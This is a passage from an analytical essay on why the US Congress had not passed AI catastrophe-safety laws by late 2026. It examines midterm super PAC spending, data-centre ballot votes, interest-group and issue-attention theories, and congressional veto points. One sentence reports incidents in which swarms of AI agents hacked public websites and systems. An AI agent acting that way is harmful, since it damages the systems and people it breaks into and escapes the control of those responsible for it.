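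Attacking Bores could still have been worthwhile if it frightened other politicians. Before the vote, Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, but that the super PACs also wanted to send other candidates a message. If the attack persuaded 20 members of Congress to keep quiet about AI safety, Leading the Future spent about $400,000 per member, and a count of races won and lost would not include that effect.

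There is some evidence that this happened. Leicht writes that the fight led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a position on AI, and some candidates to avoid the subject. But he blames spending by both networks, since each turned the races it entered into contests about AI. When politicians say nothing because they fear both sides, their silence helps Leading the Future more than Public First only because it leaves the law as it is.

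### Safe seats and contested ones

Several accounts of the November elections combine AI and cryptocurrency spending, which makes the AI spending look larger and more reckless than it was. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the two industries' total at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million in Sataua's article.

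The difference matters most for the losses. In the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning, the crypto and AI industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the losing money came from crypto, which spent more than $64 million on a single race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won.

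AI groups mostly stayed out of contested general-election races, which had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October. The two big networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores by Sledge's count. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

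Donors can build an impressive record by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, succeeded in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's *Election results* reports that AI and crypto donors got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but to judge the money's effect we would need to know how many of those candidates would have won without it.

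But money given to a member in a safe seat can still benefit the donor. A member who never faces a close election may stay in Congress for decades and chair a committee, and will probably take a donor's call. That access is worth having whether or not the money changed any votes. We learn very little about this kind of influence by counting wins and losses.

The table covers 11 of the closer races that attracted AI money. It uses White's and Sataua's figures and excludes spending by crypto groups. Some of the money went to the candidates' earlier primaries.

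| Race | AI money that helped the Republican | AI money that helped the opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million (mostly Leading the Future) | – | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million (Alliance for a Better Future) | – | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 (Public First) | – | Democrat |
| Florida 25th | $857,000 (Public First) | $260,000 (Leading the Future) | Democrat |
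| Maine Senate | $810,000 (Alliance for a Better Future) | – | Democrat |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 (Leading the Future) | – | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 (Leading the Future) | $612,000 (Guardrails Alliance) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | About $270,000 (Public First) | – | Republican |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 (Alliance for a Better Future) | – | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 (Alliance for a Better Future) | – | Democrat |
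| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 (Public First) and $977,000 (You Can Push Back) | Democrat |

AI money supported ten Republicans in these races, only one of whom won, and three Democrats, all of whom won. The candidate's party predicts the result much better than the donor's view of AI does. In Florida, the network that wants light regulation backed the winner and the one that wants stronger safeguards backed the loser, while in Colorado the candidate backed by the safety side won.

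Democrats took control of Congress that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). By late October, groups that favour AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Other wealthy donors did badly too. Elon Musk's candidate in Texas lost, and so did two billionaires who ran for office themselves (Gioino 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*). It would be a mistake to read the results as a vote on AI safety.

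South Carolina is the most likely exception. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat Darline Graham by 51.1% to 46.7%. Graham may have lost votes by accepting the industry's support, because it gave Andrews a slogan. We can't tell how many, because Republicans were losing Senate seats from Maine to Texas that year. Still, politicians tend to learn from vivid stories, and they will remember the nickname more easily than a statistical analysis.

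### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters decided 41 local measures about data centres, and the data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The data centres' one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

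This fits Olson's argument, even though ordinary residents beat some of the richest companies in the world, because the neighbours of a data centre are a concentrated interest. Suppose a data centre would take $50,000 off the value of each of the 200 nearest homes, and a $20,000 campaign would raise the chance of a ban by 50 percentage points. One homeowner who paid for the whole campaign would gain $25,000 on average, which is more than it cost, so the neighbours are in much the same position as the ten firms.

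The rules of local referendums also helped. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the group Great Lakes Neighbors United collected about 1,000 signatures to get a measure on the April ballot, and 66% of voters approved it (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)). Once the group had done that work, its supporters only had to vote. In Ohio, the volunteer movement Conserve Ohio supported ten cities and villages that voted on restrictions, and all ten passed them. The United States has no national referendums, so nobody can do the same for a federal law on frontier models.

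We also shouldn't take 40 out of 41 as a measure of national opinion. Campaigners tend to start petitions in places where people are already angry, and some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory. The voters' reasons had little to do with catastrophe. Trapnell mentions water, electricity, noise and land, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. The results show that people will organise against AI companies when they can see the harm to themselves, which they can't do with a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

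The Texas case is more encouraging for supporters of safety laws. James Talarico made ending a sales-tax exemption part of a Senate campaign, and won, even though this is the sort of policy Wilson expected to survive because nobody notices it. A campaigner in El Paso told Ruddock that people in rural counties had connected the tax break with school closures. After that, the companies could no longer count on the exemption going unnoticed, but Texas has not yet repealed it.

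### When companies ask for rules

AI politics in 2026 didn't fit the simple version of Olson's theory, which puts the companies on one side and an unorganised public on the other. The New York primary shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong, at least about elections, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

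But the money for stricter rules didn't come from 100 million households either. Campaign Legal Center calculates that AI developers, including Anthropic, and a few individuals gave more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Much of the money on both sides came from people who work in AI or have grown rich from it. Olson was right about who would pay, but his theory can't be used to predict what they will ask for.

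A company might ask for regulation because it would hurt competitors more. The economist Bruce Yandle explained this in 1983 with a story about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it closes their competitors for a day. A politician can accept the bootleggers' money while repeating the Baptists' respectable argument.

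Whether this describes AI safety depends on how a law is written. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on compliance. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that brings in $100 million. The large developer might be willing to pay that much to be rid of such rivals. But if the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, only the large developer pays, so a bootlegger would oppose it.

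The July version of the FRONTIER Act exempted any company with revenue of $5 billion or less, so it would be an odd choice for a developer that wanted to hold back start-ups. Support for a licensing system that covered everyone would be more suspicious. Anthropic could still gain from stricter rules, for instance if they forced OpenAI to take precautions that Anthropic already takes. But mixed motives don't tell us whether a law is any good, since closing shops on Sunday can reduce drinking even if bootleggers support it for profit.

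Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful groups oppose a rule that would benefit the public, the best strategy is sometimes to "fight fire with fire" by setting another private interest against them. For example, firms that audit AI models would profit from compulsory audits and are few enough to organise. But they would also want audits to be frequent and expensive, whether or not the audits made anyone safer.

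### Whether company opposition explains the missing laws

Large groups whose members each have little at stake have beaten industries before. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published a book accusing American carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise for this before a Senate committee. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. Nader was the kind of entrepreneur Wilson had in mind. But one victory doesn't show that such campaigns usually succeed, and fossil-fuel companies have been much harder to beat.

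California offers a closer test. If organised interests decide what passes, strict bills should fail when the companies object and milder ones should succeed. OpenAI and Meta opposed the strict SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. The milder SB 53 had Anthropic's support and became law a year later. These outcomes fit the theory, except that the legislature passed both bills. The companies' objections may have influenced the governor, but they didn't stop a majority of legislators from voting for SB 1047.

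A company that wants no new law gets its way whenever Congress fails to pass one, even if every candidate it supported has just lost. The reverse happened with Bores, who lost his election but whose RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Stan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but winning them is only one purpose of the money.

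Leading the Future also wants a national law that overrides state laws, which it can't get through inaction. In 2026, House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted the Great American AI Act, which offered this override in exchange for national safety duties and a stronger federal testing institute. Leicht, who admits to liking the draft, says prominent AI safety groups rejected it because of the override. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Safety groups had allied with trade unions and child-safety organisations that would not give up state laws in return for protection against catastrophe.

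Those allies are another of Olson's exceptions. They had organised for other purposes and could turn their staff and members to AI with few extra resources. They gave a diffuse public more of a voice than the simple theory predicts, and they used it to oppose a bill that would have put some safety rules into national law. Perhaps they were right to hold out for a better one. Leicht thinks the draft would probably have failed anyway, but it is hard to blame its reception on industry lobbying alone.

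The theory is weakest at explaining why Congress hasn't passed the measures that would burden companies least. Companies have strong reasons to fight licensing and liability, but far less reason to fight the bill that would write the federal testing institute into law. That bill cleared its House committee in June 2026 but still wasn't law by early December. Opposition from AI companies may well explain why Congress hasn't created a licensing system, but something else must be holding up the measures that would burden them little.

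## Following the rise and fall of attention

Congress may have left cheap measures unfinished, such as the bill on the federal testing institute, because its members were thinking about other things. If so, lawmaking on AI should increase after an alarm and decline later. The two alarms so far, which began in spring 2023 and September 2026, provide a test of this.

### Downs's five stages

Around 1970, Americans became worried about pollution much faster than pollution itself was changing. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, explained this with what he called the **issue-attention cycle**. Downs, an economist, thought that many major domestic problems went through the same five stages:

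1. Conditions are bad, and some experts are already alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem. Drivers dislike smog, for instance, but they want to keep their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some would rather not think about the problem, and some are bored. By this time another problem has usually reached the second stage.
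5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the government created at the peak almost always survive.

Problems that go through the cycle generally meet three conditions to some degree. One is that most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, so nothing in their daily lives reminds them of it. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so nobody has that daily reminder. No minority goes on experiencing it the way the poor go on experiencing poverty after everyone else has lost interest.

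Another condition is that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI clearly meets this condition, since the companies whose research worries critics also sell products that people like.

Downs's remaining condition is that the problem isn't exciting, or no longer is. AI fits this less well. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose warning set off the second alarm, compared AI development to the film *Terminator* in an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). But television can't show an AI catastrophe night after night, as it did the riots of the 1960s. It can only show people warning about one, which is less newsworthy each time.

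Downs expected pollution to hold the public's attention longer than most problems, for five reasons that Fortunato and Penteado (2018), in *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI*, set out. Four of them apply fairly well to AI:

- Pollution threatened a large part of the population, and an AI catastrophe could threaten everyone.
- People could blame pollution on a few rich and powerful villains, and only a handful of companies make frontier AI.
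- An industry could profit from cleaning up, as AI auditors would from compulsory testing.
- Almost anyone could claim to be improving the environment, and "AI safety" is a similarly roomy phrase.

Downs's other reason was that people could see pollution. By his reasoning, AI should hold attention longer than poverty did, but probably not as long as dirty air and oil spills did.

### When attention turns into law

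Downs said much less about when a surge of attention produces a law. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed that three "streams" must first come together, as the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains. People must see a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal, and political conditions, such as the public mood and who holds office, must be favourable. Kingdon called the short period when all three align a **policy window**.

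In September 2026 dozens of members of Congress wanted to address the problem, and they already had proposals, including a testing bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced almost a year earlier. But the politics were unfavourable. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", as Solender reported.

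Kingdon's theory fits this case well, but it would fit almost any failed bill, because somebody can always look back and find a stream that wasn't ready. The theory is more useful for making predictions. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the theory implies that AI bills should get further in 2027, though the president could still veto them.

Kingdon's theory also has trouble explaining why so many policies stay the same for decades, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this with **punctuated equilibrium**, meaning long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the fact that Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time. They leave everything else to small communities of specialists,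 who make small adjustments. If one interest dominates such a community and the public accepts its view of the subject, that interest has a policy monopoly.

A burst comes when outsiders get involved, often because that picture has changed. American policy on nuclear power was stable while people associated nuclear power with progress and expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents drew attention to accidents and environmental damage. Johnson's talk of innovation and Coxon's talk of extinction are similarly rival pictures of AI, and as of December 2026 neither was dominant.

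Federal crime policy went through a full burst in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues don't think anyone can tell which of the three rises caused the others, since each encourages the rest. In autumn 2026, AI had the press coverage and the interest in Congress, but voters were still far more likely to name the cost of living as their top issue.

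### Spending after three disasters

The **prevention cycle** is a related idea about what governments do rather than what people notice. After a disaster, the public accepts burdens it would have refused before, and the government does more to prevent a repeat. As memories fade, the effort shrinks. The evidence comes mainly from the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and it supports the rise in effort much better than the fall.

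The US government spent $16 billion on counterterrorism in 2001 and $260 billion in 2008, the peak year, according to the Stimson Study Group. Most of the 2008 money went abroad. Domestic counterterrorism spending peaked that year at 2.2% of the federal budget and had fallen to 1.8% by 2017.

We can work out roughly how much of the increase survived:

share of the rise kept = (later level − old level) / (peak level − old level)

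All counterterrorism spending, at home and abroad, was less than 1% of the budget in 2001, so the domestic share rose by more than 1.2 percentage points before falling by 0.4. At least two-thirds of the increase therefore remained 16 years after the attacks. Yet public attention had gone through something like Downs's cycle, with fear of terrorism returning to its long-term trend within about a decade.

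Fukushima fits the idea better. By May 2012, all 37 Japanese nuclear plants that had been running a year earlier had stopped producing electricity. World nuclear output fell by more than 10% between 2010 and 2012, but returned to its old level less than eight years later.

That may have been for the best. Electricity prices in Japanese regions rose by an average of 37% over four years, and people used less heating. Neidell and colleagues estimated that as many as 4,500 more people may have died from cold as a result, while the accident's radiation might cause perhaps 130 cancer deaths worldwide, according to models. A government that drops a preventive measure once the panic is over isn't necessarily being negligent.

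After Katrina, federal grants for reducing the damage from future disasters reached a record. But the grants are a poor measure of public attention, because much of the money depends on the president declaring a disaster and so rises in any bad hurricane season. Surveys in New Orleans are a better measure. In 2006, 30% of residents put flood prevention among their two main priorities for rebuilding, and in 2008 only 2% of voters called it their top concern. Part of that drop, though probably not most of it, comes from the change of question, since more people will rank an issue in their top two than first.

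Spending can also rise and fall in this way for sensible reasons. It is cheaper to strengthen a house while rebuilding it than to do it later. And an attack may be evidence that more attacks are coming, in which case a government should relax somewhat after several quiet years.

How long a measure lasts seems to depend a good deal on its type. Closing power plants cost Japanese households money every month, so they faced constant pressure to reopen. Counterterrorism offices had staff and budgets, and few people felt the cost. If the same holds for AI, a pause in development would be hard to sustain once the alarm passed, whereas a testing agency would probably last. Three disasters are too few to be confident about this.

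### How to place an issue in the cycle

We can find out which stage an issue has reached by counting news stories, web searches, hearings and bills each month and comparing how the counts change. News coverage and web searches should respond to an alarm within days. Hearings take weeks to arrange and bills take longer, so members may still be introducing bills after the public has lost interest.

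| What to count | What it indicates | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about AI catastrophe, as a share of all articles | How much notice editors are taking | Articles on other AI risks get into the count |
| Web searches for terms such as "AI extinction" | How curious the public is | A new film or product can cause a jump |
| Hearings on the subject, per day that Congress sits | How much time committees are giving it | The count drops to zero in a recess |
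| New bills aimed at catastrophe, leaving out duplicates | How much work members are putting in | Bills expire every two years, and members reintroduce them |

News coverage of AI is hard to count. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) ran 40 AI search terms through GDELT, a database of online news, for six countries from January 2022 to October 2024, and got 921,057 links. Keeping only recognised news sites left 178,172. Many of those pages had disappeared or were behind a paywall, so the researchers got the text of only 31,252 articles. They then used a language model to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and to classify the harms.

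The most common category was social, economic and environmental harm, so a rise in the number of articles on "AI risks" might reflect a growing debate about jobs. The choice of outlets matters too, because right-leaning American sites wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social and environmental effects.

The content of the debate is often a better guide to an issue's stage than the totals. In the second stage, people argue about whether the danger is real and assume that something can be done. Once they argue about who will pay, the issue has reached the third stage.

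### The first wave

Events from 2023 to early 2025 look a lot like Downs's cycle. Specialists had worried about AI for decades while the public took little notice. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. That month Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. By the end of the year, Britain and the United States had announced testing institutes.

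In 2024 the argument turned to costs. The fight over California's SB 1047 was largely about what the bill would do to developers, and the governor vetoed it. Mitt Romney introduced a Senate bill in December, too late for it to advance. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

But it is easy to choose events that fit a theory, and some evidence contradicts this one. The share of speeches in national parliaments that mentioned AI was higher in early 2026 than in 2023, including speeches that had nothing to do with work. Research cited in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that news coverage of generative AI spikes around breakthroughs and policy debates, rather than rising and falling once as Downs described. Concern about catastrophe may have faded while interest in AI grew, but showing this would require counting mentions of each separately.

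State laws are a bigger problem for Downs's account. California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act in the second half of 2025, about two years after the first alarm began and before the second. Baumgartner and colleagues' explanation is that American government offers campaigns many places to seek legislation. A campaign that fails in Congress can turn to a state legislature, where it needs fewer allies and much less national attention.

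### The second wave

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares in the company to speak out. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, said publicly that they also thought human extinction was possible.

Congress reacted within a day. On 9 September, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Solender reported that by 11 September dozens of members, mostly Democrats, wanted urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Ted Lieu was already privately pressing House Democratic leaders for one.

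Some members' remarks closely matched Downs's description of the second stage. Representative Greg Landsman called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with the national debt, which would take decades and a lot of courage to fix. Other members went directly to the costs. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of Lieu's "kill switch" bill, said that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. A senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

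The House then recessed without voting on any of the frontier safety bills. The White House accord followed on 29 September, the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and the MONITOR Act twelve weeks after Coxon's post.

As of early December, attention in Congress had not obviously faded. But the new bills are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because a detailed bill takes months to write. Several members cared enough in the autumn to have their staff start drafting, but the public may have stopped paying attention by the time the bills appeared.

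The first months of 2027 should settle the matter. Many Democrats talked in September about AI as a job for the next Congress, and they will have the majority they were waiting for. These would be signs that the wave is fading:

- House leaders set up no select committee, although most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support.
- Members reintroduce the December bills with no more cosponsors than before, and with few Republicans among them.
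- Committees hold fewer hearings on frontier AI per sitting day in the spring than they did in November and December.
- A company misses one of the accord's deadlines and no committee asks it why.

The raw number of bills won't be a useful measure of attention, because members will reintroduce many old ones within weeks. Falling attention wouldn't always mean neglect. If Congress passed a strong law in March and newspaper coverage fell in April, that would be a success. Downs's theory is about problems that lose attention while they are still largely unsolved.

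### A warning instead of a disaster

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a **focusing event**. The standard examples are disasters, such as the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents that Thomas Birkland compares in *After Disaster*. In September 2026, a researcher had resigned and written a post, but there had been no disaster.

Whether that counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. Kingdon included powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences, which would easily cover Coxon's post. Birkland (2018) thinks this is too broad. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl 2005) summarises a narrower definition, in which a focusing event is sudden and rare, and the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. It also does harm, or reveals harm to come, that is concentrated in one place or group. Coxon's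 post was sudden, and everyone could read it at once, but it did no harm itself, and the harm it described would not be concentrated in one place or group.

Members of Congress could have read since 2023 that the heads of the leading AI companies considered extinction a serious risk. Those executives kept running their companies, so a sceptic could dismiss their warning as a way to make their products sound powerful. Coxon gave up money to say much the same thing, which made a commercial motive harder to suspect. This makes the post more credible as a report of what some people at Anthropic believe, but it adds much less to the evidence that they are right.

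The main weakness of a warning as a focusing event is probably that anybody can contradict it, whereas nobody can deny that a tanker has spilled its oil. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had rejected Coxon's warning by 10 September, while other AI researchers supported it. This dispute is consistent with *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), which found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event.

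Disasters seem more likely to lead to legislation when their damage is visible. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to politics that were already polarised. The warnings of 2026 look much more like Three Mile Island, because they had no visible victims and within a week the president was calling the danger a hoax.

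However, the warnings had some basis in earlier events. In their letter asking for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to a sandpile, where grains fall steadily for a long time before one more causes a landslide. Coxon's post may have been the last grain after a year of smaller incidents, in which case one person didn't cause the whole reaction.

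*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a "warning shot", a real but limited AI disaster, is not enough on its own to bring action, though people who worry about AI often assume it would be. The developers in the model are racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. Because the loser gets next to nothing anyway, learning that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought hardly changes their decision. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning shot makes them go faster. The disaster helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. The model is deliberately simple, and real developers may be more cautious, but it is a good reason not to rely on alarm in place of a law.

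### What remains after the peak

Fortunato and Penteado review Howlett's objections to Downs's cycle. Howlett argued that it is really linear rather than cyclical, that Downs was vague about which problems it covers, and that studies had found no evidence for it. Fortunato and Penteado reject the last objection. McComas and Shanahan, for example, found a similar pattern in 15 years of newspaper coverage of climate change.

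By the late 1970s, few Americans still named pollution, Downs's own example, among the country's biggest problems. But polls that repeated the same questions over the years showed that support for protecting the environment had lasted, according to Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*.

Downs did say that a problem usually gets more attention after the cycle than before it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the policy areas where the comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

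Subjects vary a lot around the average. Attention to welfare policy peaked in the 1960s, and Peters and Hogwood counted about one organisational change a year before then and two a year afterwards. Attention to transport peaked in the same decade, but its changes fell from about 2.2 a year to 1.8, after adjusting for their last "decade" being twelve and a half years long. Reorganising an office also doesn't necessarily mean it does more work. Their evidence supports Downs on the whole, though not for every subject.

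They also found that agencies are replaced more often than they are abolished. This is roughly what happened to the American AI testing institute, which was renamed but has lasted longer than the executive order that created it. The institute is the clearest result of the first wave still present in Washington, and it meant that the House committee that voted in June 2026 to write it into law could protect an existing body instead of having to design a new one.

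It is less certain that attention causes any of this. Peters and Hogwood compared the government's activity with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In 11 of 12 policy areas, activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one. If the peaks had fallen at random, we would expect about four. But a decade is a long time, and a war or a recession can raise concern and activity together.

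Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* reports research that drew on 268 scholarly histories of domestic policy since 1945 and counted only the changes that those histories treated as significant. Such changes were no more common when the public considered an issue the country's most important problem. Sustained news coverage and public concern usually did not change how policymakers built coalitions with one another. Attention can get a bill written, as it did several times in the autumn of 2026, but the bill's sponsors still have to assemble a majority and get a vote.

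## Checking the legislature's own rules and other countries' choices

A bill with majority support can still never get a vote. If that happened to AI safety bills in 2026, members of Congress may have been willing to act but unable to. Another possible explanation is that they held back because other countries would share the benefits of American caution or take advantage of it. Either explanation could be true even if voters cared deeply and companies never lobbied.

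### Where a bill can fail

A **veto point** is a stage at which a person or group can stop a bill. An ordinary bill in Congress has to get past at least five.

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | AI bills in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, by not scheduling it | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill had been with a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| House floor | The Speaker and other majority leaders, by not calling a vote | None of the eleven bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September |
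| Senate floor | Any 41 of the 100 senators | In mid-September the leading safety bills had no date for a vote |
| Agreement on one text | Either chamber | No frontier safety bill had got this far by early December |
| President's desk | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto | No frontier safety bill had got this far by early December |

If a bill has an 80% chance of surviving each of five stages, its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it will probably fail. It also has to get through them all before the two-year Congress ends, which for these bills means 3 January 2027.

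The committees worked fairly well. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, and its senior Democrat, Representative Zoe Lofgren, thanked colleagues in both parties, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026). *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the committee's Democrats, records that several amendments passed by voice vote, which committees seldom use to settle bitter disputes.

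Those ten bills are presumably most of the eleven Saxena counted. At least one, on guidelines for federal data, had little to do with catastrophe and gave AI companies almost no reason to oppose it. If the House delayed even that bill, resistance to safety rules can't be the only reason for the delay.

Lack of time is a more plausible reason, and House Republicans gave it in early September. *House Republicans may stick around* (Wu, 2026) reported that they expected to deal only with must-pass bills, such as the annual defence policy bill. Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, doubted that the House could even debate AI data centres before the end of the year. A week later, Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) reported that the defence and farm bills would themselves have to wait until after the election.

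Yet the House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs on 16 September, two weeks after Simpson spoke. The day before, St. George (2026) had reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that nobody expected a vote on AI regulation soon. McDaniel (2026) noted in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House then went home early. The leaders' priorities seem to have mattered more than the shortage of time, since they found time for the AI-related bill they wanted and left some unused.

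The calendar mattered more after the election. Congress returned to the bills it had postponed, and the government was funded only until 11 December, according to PBS News Hour.

### Proposals for a select committee

No single committee is responsible for AI. A bill that set up a testing programme, made developers liable and allowed emergency shutdowns could go to the committees on science, the judiciary and homeland security, and any of them could delay it. Several members therefore want a **select committee**, which a legislature creates for a particular subject, usually for a limited time.

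Senator Ben Ray Luján joined Gallego and Lieu on 29 September by asking for a Senate panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised the idea again in a November letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress also favours a joint committee, mainly to deal with AI systems that automate AI research.

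The disagreement is mostly about jurisdiction. Solender reported that some members privately objected to the new panel, saying it would clash with existing committees. If a select committee can write bills, it takes work from chairs whose help it may need later. If it can't, it avoids that conflict but has to persuade another committee to act on its findings. The House's select committee on China, for example, can investigate and make recommendations but can't send a bill to the floor.

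A select committee could save time and build expertise, but it wouldn't change who controls the House floor or how many votes a bill needs in the Senate. Its creation therefore wouldn't be a sign that a law was close.

### Sixty votes and a signature

Senators can keep debating most bills until 60 of them vote to stop, so 41 can block one. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the new Senate. Even if all 56 agreed, they would need four Republicans to pass a safety bill and 11 to override a veto.

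It isn't absurd to hope for four Republican votes. Josh Hawley already has a testing bill, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a "kill switch" bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). But each Republican would have to vote for another senator's bill, and senators said in September that none of the proposals was advancing.

A special procedure lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority if each part mainly concerns spending or taxes. Congress could probably fund a testing institute this way, but not create a licensing system.

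A president can also hold up a bill that has almost no opponents. In mid-2026 both chambers passed a popular bipartisan housing bill, but Donald Trump refused to sign it until Congress also passed an unrelated voting bill, which lacked the votes in the Senate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the dispute interrupted most other business in Congress. A bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session. But House leaders who expect trouble from a president of their own party may not hold a vote.

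### How the dispute over state laws held up safety rules

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a model is the same product in every state, so companies should face one set of rules instead of fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was still making this case in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opponents want a national floor, a minimum that states may exceed, and fear that Congress will set a ceiling that stops states from adopting stricter rules.

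Legislators who disagree about whether federal law should override state laws can all want federal safety rules and still block them. Suppose 45 senators would vote for safety rules only if state laws survived, 35 would do so only if the bill overrode state laws, and 20 would always vote no. Then 80 senators want federal safety rules, but a bill that spares state laws gets 45 votes and a bill that overrides them gets 35, both short of the 60 needed. Senators who want to override state laws also have a reason to refuse a separate vote on safety, because they can trade their support for safety rules to get the override.

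An earlier attempt to block state AI regulation had left little trust. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on such regulation into a budget bill without comparable national safety rules, Broadband Breakfast reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

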